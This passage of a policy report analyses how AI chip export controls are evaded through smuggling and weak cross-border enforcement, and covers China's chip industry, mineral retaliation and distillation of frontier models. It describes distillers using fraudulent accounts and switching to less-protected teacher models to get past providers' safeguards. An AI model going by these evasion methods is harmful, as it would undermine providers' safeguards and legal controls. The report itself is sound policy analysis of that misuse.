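The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch's total for both years is about 466,000 chips, under 25% more than the 378,000 from the other two estimates combined. But its total in H100-equivalents is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which are much more powerful than the H100. The evidence supports at least a large share, since prosecutors allege that some of the diverted servers contained B200s, and the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the black market.

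The similar results provide less confirmation than three independent studies would, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took the structure and some of the numbers of its resale model from CNAS. Only Epoch's diversion model, with its list of cases, uses mostly different evidence, and its result depends on the detection rate.

### Enforcement across borders

Detection is low partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security has to follow chips through countries that have no duty to enforce its rules. Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs (*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Singapore's police can act only if someone also breaks Singapore's law, for example by lying about who will receive a server.

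Singapore and the United States have not worked together closely. Singapore opened its investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025 and says it learned of American interest in the company only that June, when the bureau came to check on shipments. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore complained that it had received little American help. The ministry also accused Super Micro of limited cooperation in a related investigation, though the company says it was responsive.

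Inspections can come too late. Prosecutors allege that when a Commerce Department officer went to inspect servers in December 2025, the servers were already in China and Sun made false statements to the officer. Private checks can also fail. Epoch quotes reporting that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation of one broker's $120 million order because it was so large, yet Epoch counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

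The government's response to Megaspeed was also slow. American authorities began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month, 17 months before the Commerce Department blacklisted it.

Commentators disagree about whether the listing adds much. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that it will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI chips. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and the department left out the designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever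 they are made. If so, the gap mainly affects weaker chips.

Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a Chinese national who had conspired to export AI chips received a sentence of one year and one day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). A company such as Hao Global can be fined up to twice what it gained. If it has a 25% chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected fine is half the gain, so the risk of prison or of losing the chips has to provide the rest of the deterrent. The real chance of a fine may be lower, because Epoch's detection rate includes cases that journalists found but nobody prosecuted.

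### Why a tighter rule can make smuggling pay more

A smuggler's profit depends on how much more buyers in China will pay than the chips cost elsewhere. In two cases on Epoch's list, dealers resold chips worth $180 million for $230 million, and chips worth $50 million for $103 million. Buyers pay such prices only if they can't get something nearly as good legally. A new rule that removes the legal alternative can raise the price of smuggled chips, even if it does not mention them.

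Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dealer can buy an H100 for $25,000 and the expected penalty for smuggling it is $12,000. As long as buyers can legally import a weaker chip, they will pay $35,000 for the H100. The dealer would gain $10,000, which is less than the expected penalty. If the government then bans the weaker chip and buyers offer $45,000, the gain rises to $20,000 and smuggling becomes profitable. To prevent this, officials would have to raise the chance of detection or the punishment when they tighten the rule.

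The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China between April and July 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in China in those months, about $400 million of it through a single seller. Epoch believes the restriction increased the incentive to smuggle and partly explains why smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The newspaper's figure covers only the months of the ban, so it can't show a rise on its own. Epoch's estimates for 2025 aren't independent evidence of a rise, because Epoch assumed that vendors could sell more during the ban and raised the upper limit to 40,000 chips a year. Nvidia's B200 also became available at about the same time, and Chinese developers would have wanted it whether or not they could buy H20s. The Super Micro-linked scheme, which allegedly sent $510 million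 of servers to China just after the restriction began, had started in about October 2023.

Better evidence comes from July, when the United States lifted the restriction. Demand for smuggled chips then appeared to fall, according to Epoch, as one would expect if some buyers had been using them in place of H20s.

Allowing sales of the H200 should have a similar effect. Trump announced the decision on the same day prosecutors unveiled Operation Gatekeeper, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). CyberScoop noted that the Justice Department was still prosecuting people for selling the same technology. But a licence reduces demand for smuggled chips only if the legal ones arrive, and few H200s had arrived by July 2026. Epoch does not know whether the black market recovered after Beijing restricted imports of the H20.

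## How the target state responds

A company trying to get around an export control can't change its home market, but a state can. China has funded domestic substitutes and kept foreign products out while the substitutes improve. In 2025, for example, it restricted imports of the H20, a chip that Chinese companies had bought in very large numbers. It has also retaliated against industries in the country imposing the controls and bargained over the controls themselves.

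### China's own chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shipped about 507,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million).

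Part of the difference comes from manufacturing. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, has to use older machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the one its Taiwanese rival TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer. A defect can occur anywhere on a wafer, so the yield (the share of chips that work) falls exponentially with the area of each piece of silicon, or die. In Epoch's example, 70% of phone-chip dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. For a die of area A, the yield is then

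yield = 0.7^(A / 137)

This gives a yield of 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die, which is close to the largest that can be made. On the same assumption, the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025 would have a yield of about 18%, and the 400-square-millimetre dies in its 2026 chip about 35%. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason. SMIC is also slow. It takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

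High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data, is an even tighter limit. The United States has banned its export to China since December 2024, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, China's largest maker of this type of memory chip, reportedly has a yield of 20% to 30% on its newest HBM, compared with about 70% at the South Korean company SK hynix.

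Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the ban. Its forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 depends heavily on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
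| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips need foreign HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high because it includes output from XMC, a smaller company for which Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM.

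The supply of processor dies is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend dies. Huawei's competitors face the same memory shortage. Cambricon, which hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, also needs HBM and must compete with other customers for SMIC's capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

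### Keeping foreign chips out

China restricted H20 imports after the United States had lifted its own restriction in July 2025. In the short run, this served the aim of the American controls, because it left Chinese companies with less computing power than American law allowed them. How much China gave up depends on what the chips are used for. The H20s it had imported by April 2025 had only a quarter of the processing power that Epoch expects from Huawei's 2026 chips, but about one and a half times their memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models.

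China's part in the slow start of H200 sales is harder to isolate, because the public record does not show how much of the delay each government caused. The chips the United States had approved by May 2026 included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to the Associated Press, so American refusals can't explain why Congress was told in July of only "minimal exports", as AsiaOne reported. China did not approve any deliveries until August, so the lack of Chinese approval was probably one obstacle. But Nvidia also said that the American licences came with strict conditions, which may also have slowed sales.

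China may have been more willing to allow imports of the H200 because Huawei had nothing as good. The H200 has the same processing power as an H100. The average Ascend chip in Epoch's forecast has about 60% as much, which is four times as much as an H20.

Huawei gains from either restriction. It expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. It based this forecast on orders it had already received.

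### Minerals and bargaining over the rule

China can also economically harm a country that imposes controls on it. In December 2024, the month of the HBM ban, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. Observers widely saw this as retaliation for the Biden administration's expanded chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

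The better-known controls on rare earths had a different origin. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in powerful magnets and other products. In April 2025 it put export controls on seven of them after President Trump had announced new tariffs on many countries. In October it widened the controls and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The rare-earth controls were therefore not simply a response to chip controls, but once they were in place, China could use them to bargain over any American measure, including chip controls.

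American officials have acknowledged this link. When the government moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October, China suspended its newest export controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Nvidia had also lobbied for the H20 sales, so we can't credit the reversal to China's bargaining alone, but China could offer rare earths in exchange and a company could not.

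There are limits to what China can get this way. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi. China's foreign ministry threatened "necessary measures" the next day. But a week later, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January 2027. It had already extended the pause on its newer rare-earth controls to 10 January.

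These short extensions let China keep the threat without carrying it out. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China had not eliminated its export-control regime. Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to American military users remains. Repeated threats also hurt China because they give other countries a reason to find new suppliers, which American officials already urge their partners to do.

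### Do controls speed up Chinese chip making?

Some critics of the controls believe that they speed up the Chinese industry they are supposed to hold back. Lutnick relied on a similar idea in July 2025, when he argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The argument has four premises:

1. Controls create protected demand, because buyers who can't get American chips have to buy Chinese ones.
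2. That demand brings investment in Chinese chip making.
3. The investment produces chips comparable to American ones.
4. Those chips would not have come as soon without the controls.

US export controls at first did little to protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. By April 2025 Chinese buyers had spent more than twice as much on Nvidia's H20 chips as Huawei earned from AI chips in all of 2025, and companies could also rent or smuggle stronger chips. The protection later became much stronger, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share in China had "dropped to zero". But the United States was allowing H20 sales by then, so part of the protection came from Beijing. A government can protect its market whatever American law allows. The controls may still explain why Beijing wanted to do so, since it is risky to depend on a supplier that Washington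 can cut off.

Chinese chip makers are clearly investing, but much of the money has origins other than U.S. export controls. China set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei released the software for programming its Ascend chips in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List and four years before the first general controls on AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT earned a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly by selling ordinary memory while prices were high, and its share prospectus lists no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) project.

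This history shows that China would have invested without the chip controls, but not that it would have invested as much. Protected demand also gives Huawei user testing that it couldn't easily buy. As Chinese developers move more work onto Ascend chips, they find faults in Huawei's software that the company can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the chips' performance faster than their specifications suggest, though it says the process is only beginning.

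**Comparable chips.** The evidence so far is against the premise that Huawei's chips are comparable to Nvidia's for training. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

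Huawei is closer to Nvidia in chips for running models, because the 950DT's memory bandwidth is similar to the H100's. *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, in The Straits Times, reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of these chips to run its models at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has also brought the launch of its next chip forward from late 2027 to the first quarter, but has admitted that supply cannot keep up.

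A delay of several years can be enough if the controls are meant to preserve the United States' lead, but not if they are meant to prevent China from ever having a certain amount of computing power. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the United States would keep its lead. Huawei's output would still be more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026.

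Export controls have probably slowed the supply of Chinese AI chips while giving Chinese factories a stronger reason to learn to make every part of them. Limits on chip sales push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, but limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) make it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. Huawei used foreign parts when it could get them. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei circumvented the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. With no controls at all, Huawei would probably have more and better chips, but foreign factories would make more of the parts.

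The controls also influence which technology Huawei pursues. It plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. The export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. At Besi, a leading maker of such tools, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei appears to be substituting stacking for better lithography, but it might have tried stacking anyway, since Nvidia is expected to do it in 2028. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030.

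The argument is therefore stronger against a control on chips alone, which would create demand for Chinese chips and leave Chinese firms free to buy the tools and memory to meet it. Under the present combination of controls, the shortage of parts is likely to outweigh the extra demand until at least 2028. Allowing more chip sales might not undo the acceleration, because China could refuse the chips, as it did with the H20.

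### Countries in between

Countries that host data centres or handle the chip trade can lose a lot of investment because of the controls, even though they are not the target. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) in data-centre investment since 2021, and Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026. The day after the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom fell by nearly 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

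Chinese customers are a large part of this business. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that renting chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A host government that strictly enforced American controls could drive these customers away.

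The hosts also need American chips, which gives Washington leverage over them. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklistings, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia has announced that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Singapore has begun talks with American officials to preserve legitimate companies' access to advanced technology.

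## Distillation from frontier models

A developer that can't buy, rent or smuggle enough chips can still benefit from another developer's computing through distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). If the teacher is a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, the student can acquire some of its abilities without the developer having to repeat the teacher's training.

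### How the student learns

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match these probabilities. The standard method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, adjusts the student to minimise

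loss = (1 − α) × [−log p(y)] + α × τ² × Σᵢ q_τ(i) × log(q_τ(i) / p_τ(i))

Here p stands for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's. The first term is large when the student gives a low probability to y, the correct token in the training data. The second term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The developer chooses α to balance the two. A temperature τ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. The factor τ² keeps the flattening from shrinking the second term's influence.

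Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, while the student assigns them 60%, 30% and 10%. With τ at 1, the sum in the second term is about 0.23. To bring it to zero, the student has to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for the wrong answers.

Companies that sell access to frontier models generally don't reveal all these probabilities. An outsider gets only text, and trains the student to predict the teacher's answer token by token:

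loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss for that token is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, whatever probability the teacher gave "Sydney". The student could still learn the teacher's probabilities from how often each word appears across many answers to the same prompt, but this takes far more answers than training on the probabilities directly.

Text answers transfer style, format and step-by-step methods well, especially if they include the teacher's reasoning, but they transfer factual knowledge badly unless the examples happen to contain the facts. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the examples did not cover. With either method, a small student also cannot store all of a large teacher's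 knowledge.

Safeguards may not transfer either. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes this argument. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it, but the argument is plausible because a distiller has little reason to collect refusals, and the filters that a company runs alongside its model don't become part of the student.

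### Who may distil what

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller models built on open models (ones that anyone can download) from Alibaba and Meta. DeepSeek owned R1, and the licences of the Alibaba and Meta models allowed it to build on them.

Using a competitor's model as the teacher usually requires permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar, according to a Reuters investigation published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal. A company that ignores the terms breaches a contract, but whether it also infringes intellectual property is disputed. Anthropic also alleges that accounts were opened with stolen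 payment cards, which can be a crime regardless of how the customer uses the output.

Distillation is a form of substitution under compute thresholds and chip controls, but it is strategic adaptation only if the developer would have distilled less without those measures. American firms also distil to save money, and Chinese firms would still do some distillation if they had unlimited chips. But a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

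### Two levers at once

A distilled model may stay below a compute threshold because its count omits most of the compute used to train the model it learned from. Some researchers would include that compute, but New York has removed distilled models from its law.

Chip controls lose some of their effect for a similar reason, because the teacher's developer has already done the expensive training on chips that the student's developer could not buy. The amounts of computing differ enormously. Suppose a distiller collects 150 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a teacher that performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Writing the answers takes

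150 million × 2,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² FLOP

This is 0.6% of the EU threshold, and a frontier teacher's training may have exceeded it many times over. The distiller benefits mainly from what the teacher learned in a training run that the distiller did not pay for, and gains very little computing from the queries themselves.

A distiller still needs chips to pre-train a base model and then train it on the teacher's answers. Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, since fewer chips mean less distillation as well as less ordinary training. It also says that distillation undermines the controls by giving Chinese firms another way to close the gap. Both can be true, but controls limit distillation less tightly than they limit pre-training, because distillation needs less compute. If the student performs 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token when it runs, training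 it once on all the answers in the example would take about three times that per token, or 5 × 10²² FLOP in total. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 60 times as much.

### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer commercially in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. It said the campaigns focused on reasoning, programming and using software tools, and that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

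*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies. The table gives the counts it published for five of them in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), with daily averages calculated from those counts.

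| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's daily average is about two and a half times the rate in the June letter. Either the campaign accelerated or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. The counts also don't measure how many training examples each company obtained. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, so part of the traffic also served customers. For Moonshot, Anthropic says only that the company saved at least some of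 these exchanges.

Other American developers have made similar claims. In a letter to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' capabilities, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google reported distillation attempts that month without naming anyone, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

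The US government went further than the companies. In April, White House adviser Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

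The accused firms have said little. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February (Liu, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, 2026), and Mint reported no public response from the three firms that Anthropic had named. In July Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and credited its own innovations (C4ISRNET, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026).

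China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to NDTV. They made no concrete commitments.

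Anthropic attributed the campaigns using data that it and its partners hold, so outsiders can't check the attribution. As of the day after its February statement, it had not announced any lawsuits, which would have let the accused firms contest the evidence. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction online, where many pointed to Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. That history makes the complaint look hypocritical, but it isn't evidence about whether the exchanges took place.

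Chinese research papers provide evidence of distillation that does not depend on the American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found researchers openly describing the use of American models to train Chinese ones. In one paper from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described generating training material with GPT-4. These papers show that the practice is common, though the published projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

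Chinese government documents only partly support the American agencies' description of Chinese strategy. Eight Chinese agencies published a policy package in January 2026 that encourages distillation for use in manufacturing, but according to Reuters, Chinese government documents do not tell companies to distil American models.

### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

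DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 contains one of the clearest experiments on how much a student can learn. DeepSeek took a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and improved it in two ways. One version learned from examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, about 800,000 in all. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the results were:

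| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |
| 32-billion-parameter student, distilled from R1 | 72.6% |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student, distilled from R1 | 28.9% |

Distillation brought the larger student close to its teacher's performance and worked much better than training the same model by trial and error. The smallest student's score shows how much model size matters. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond AI's current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

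Even a small number of examples can help. In the s1 experiment, also from 2025, a team led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Its score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 50%, a gain of seven correct answers on a 30-question test. A thousand examples can't contain much new mathematics, so they probably helped the model use what it had learned in earlier training. If so, the result depended heavily on Alibaba's work on the base model.

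Both experiments tested skills whose answers are easy to check, and neither tested how much a frontier developer would gain from distillation. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It also says better reasoning carried over to subjects the examples barely covered. This would go well beyond what Gudibande's team found in 2023, perhaps because the newer students learn from full reasoning rather than short answers. But Anthropic published no figures with the claim.

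The best evidence against the strong claim is another experiment in the R1 paper, in which DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 using reinforcement learning and no worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71% on the competition. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that such training could work, but learning from that result is not distillation. American models may still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek later acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and said that it had not added them on purpose.

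Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had created R1 by a distillation attack. He noted that the R1 paper describes using external data. The R1-Zero result makes it unlikely that R1 got most of its reasoning ability from such data.

Chinese firms have also published methods that they could not have copied from a chatbot's answers. DeepSeek designed a way for models to process long texts with much less memory, and Moonshot adapted a more efficient training procedure so that it stayed stable in very large runs. But it has since become harder to tell independent research from borrowing. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help with research on model design, which is not distillation but still draws on an American model.

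People who believe the strong claim often point to how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Just Security puts the average lag for Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months. Many of the leading open models are also Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open models about four months behind the frontier, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

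If Chinese firms were distilling, we would expect a short lag, but other causes would produce one too. A developer that follows others knows which approaches work and can read much of the research behind them. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each capability over time. At the rates of improvement Epoch cites, a developer seven months behind needs only 38% to 71% as much compute as the first one did. Developers may also train their models to do well on the published tests, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

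Cheaper training probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%. If each country put the same share of its computing into its largest training run, Chinese developers would be more than seven months behind. But several companies split the American total and use much of it to serve customers, so the national shares don't show the size of each country's largest runs. Just Security also reports the Brookings Institution's more modest view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese firms get near the frontier with far less compute.

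The public evidence supports that view better than the US official's. Distillation has probably saved Chinese firms time and money, especially in reasoning and programming. It cannot account for their base models, and nobody has published an estimate of how far behind the firms would be without it.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Anthropic has banned accounts, demanded proof of identity from suspicious customers and trained classifiers to flag requests typical of distillation. It also now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training another model but also less useful to honest researchers who study how models reason.

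One of Anthropic's measures caused a public dispute. When the company released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that it would send some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). Anthropic cited national security and its ban on building competing systems as reasons for the restriction, while WinBuzzer (2026) described it as a safeguard against distillation. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company said it expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they might unknowingly test a weaker model, which could distort their evaluations.

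Anthropic apologised within days and made the switch visible. According to a statement that Willison also quoted, it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, and because a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly, affecting fewer innocent users. A visible safeguard is therefore somewhat weaker or more intrusive.

A later measure affects ordinary software developers. On several recent models, customers with new accounts can no longer change earlier parts of a conversation that includes Claude's reasoning. On Anthropic's newest models, the rule covers old accounts too. Distillers exploit such changes, but developers also make them for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that some developers' programs will return errors until they adjust the code. Developers can instead have the reasoning removed,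 but Claude may then produce much more text, which raises their costs.

Early results suggest that the safeguards work. In October Anthropic reported that they left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest and blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company can count only the distillation it recognises. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and the s1 team needed only 1,000 examples. But a small sample can't teach everything a large one can, so the cut could still matter a great deal for a frontier developer.

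Distillers can also switch to another teacher model. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it judged less well protected. One company's defences may therefore do little to slow a distiller unless competitors adopt similar ones. If most competitors did so and the strong claim is right, Chinese progress in the skills that distillers target should slow noticeably. Looking for that slowdown would test the claim better than measuring the length of the lag, though tighter chip controls in the same months could also cause it.

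Uren doubts that the US government can do much to stop distillation. Students, professors and programmers in China also pay unauthorised resellers for access to American models, and some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations with the models to AI developers, so the resale market would survive even if developers stopped buying access themselves. Export controls on Anthropic's best models, which the government lifted at the end of June, would probably have stopped their distillation, but only by keeping almost everyone from using them.

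Uren thinks penalties for particular companies are more promising. But in June 2026, the Trump administration held off on adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its trade blacklist because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. China has since threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

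## Lobbying over definitions and applying them once they are law

A company that stays under a compute threshold or relies on distillation has to do so again for every new model. If it can change what the law covers, one lobbying campaign benefits it until lawmakers return to the subject. Definitions are an efficient target because the duties in a safety law depend on them. Suppose a law requires developers to report every "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If lawmakers redefine the phrase to cover fewer events, developers have less to report, even though the law's name, reporting duty and deadline stay the same.

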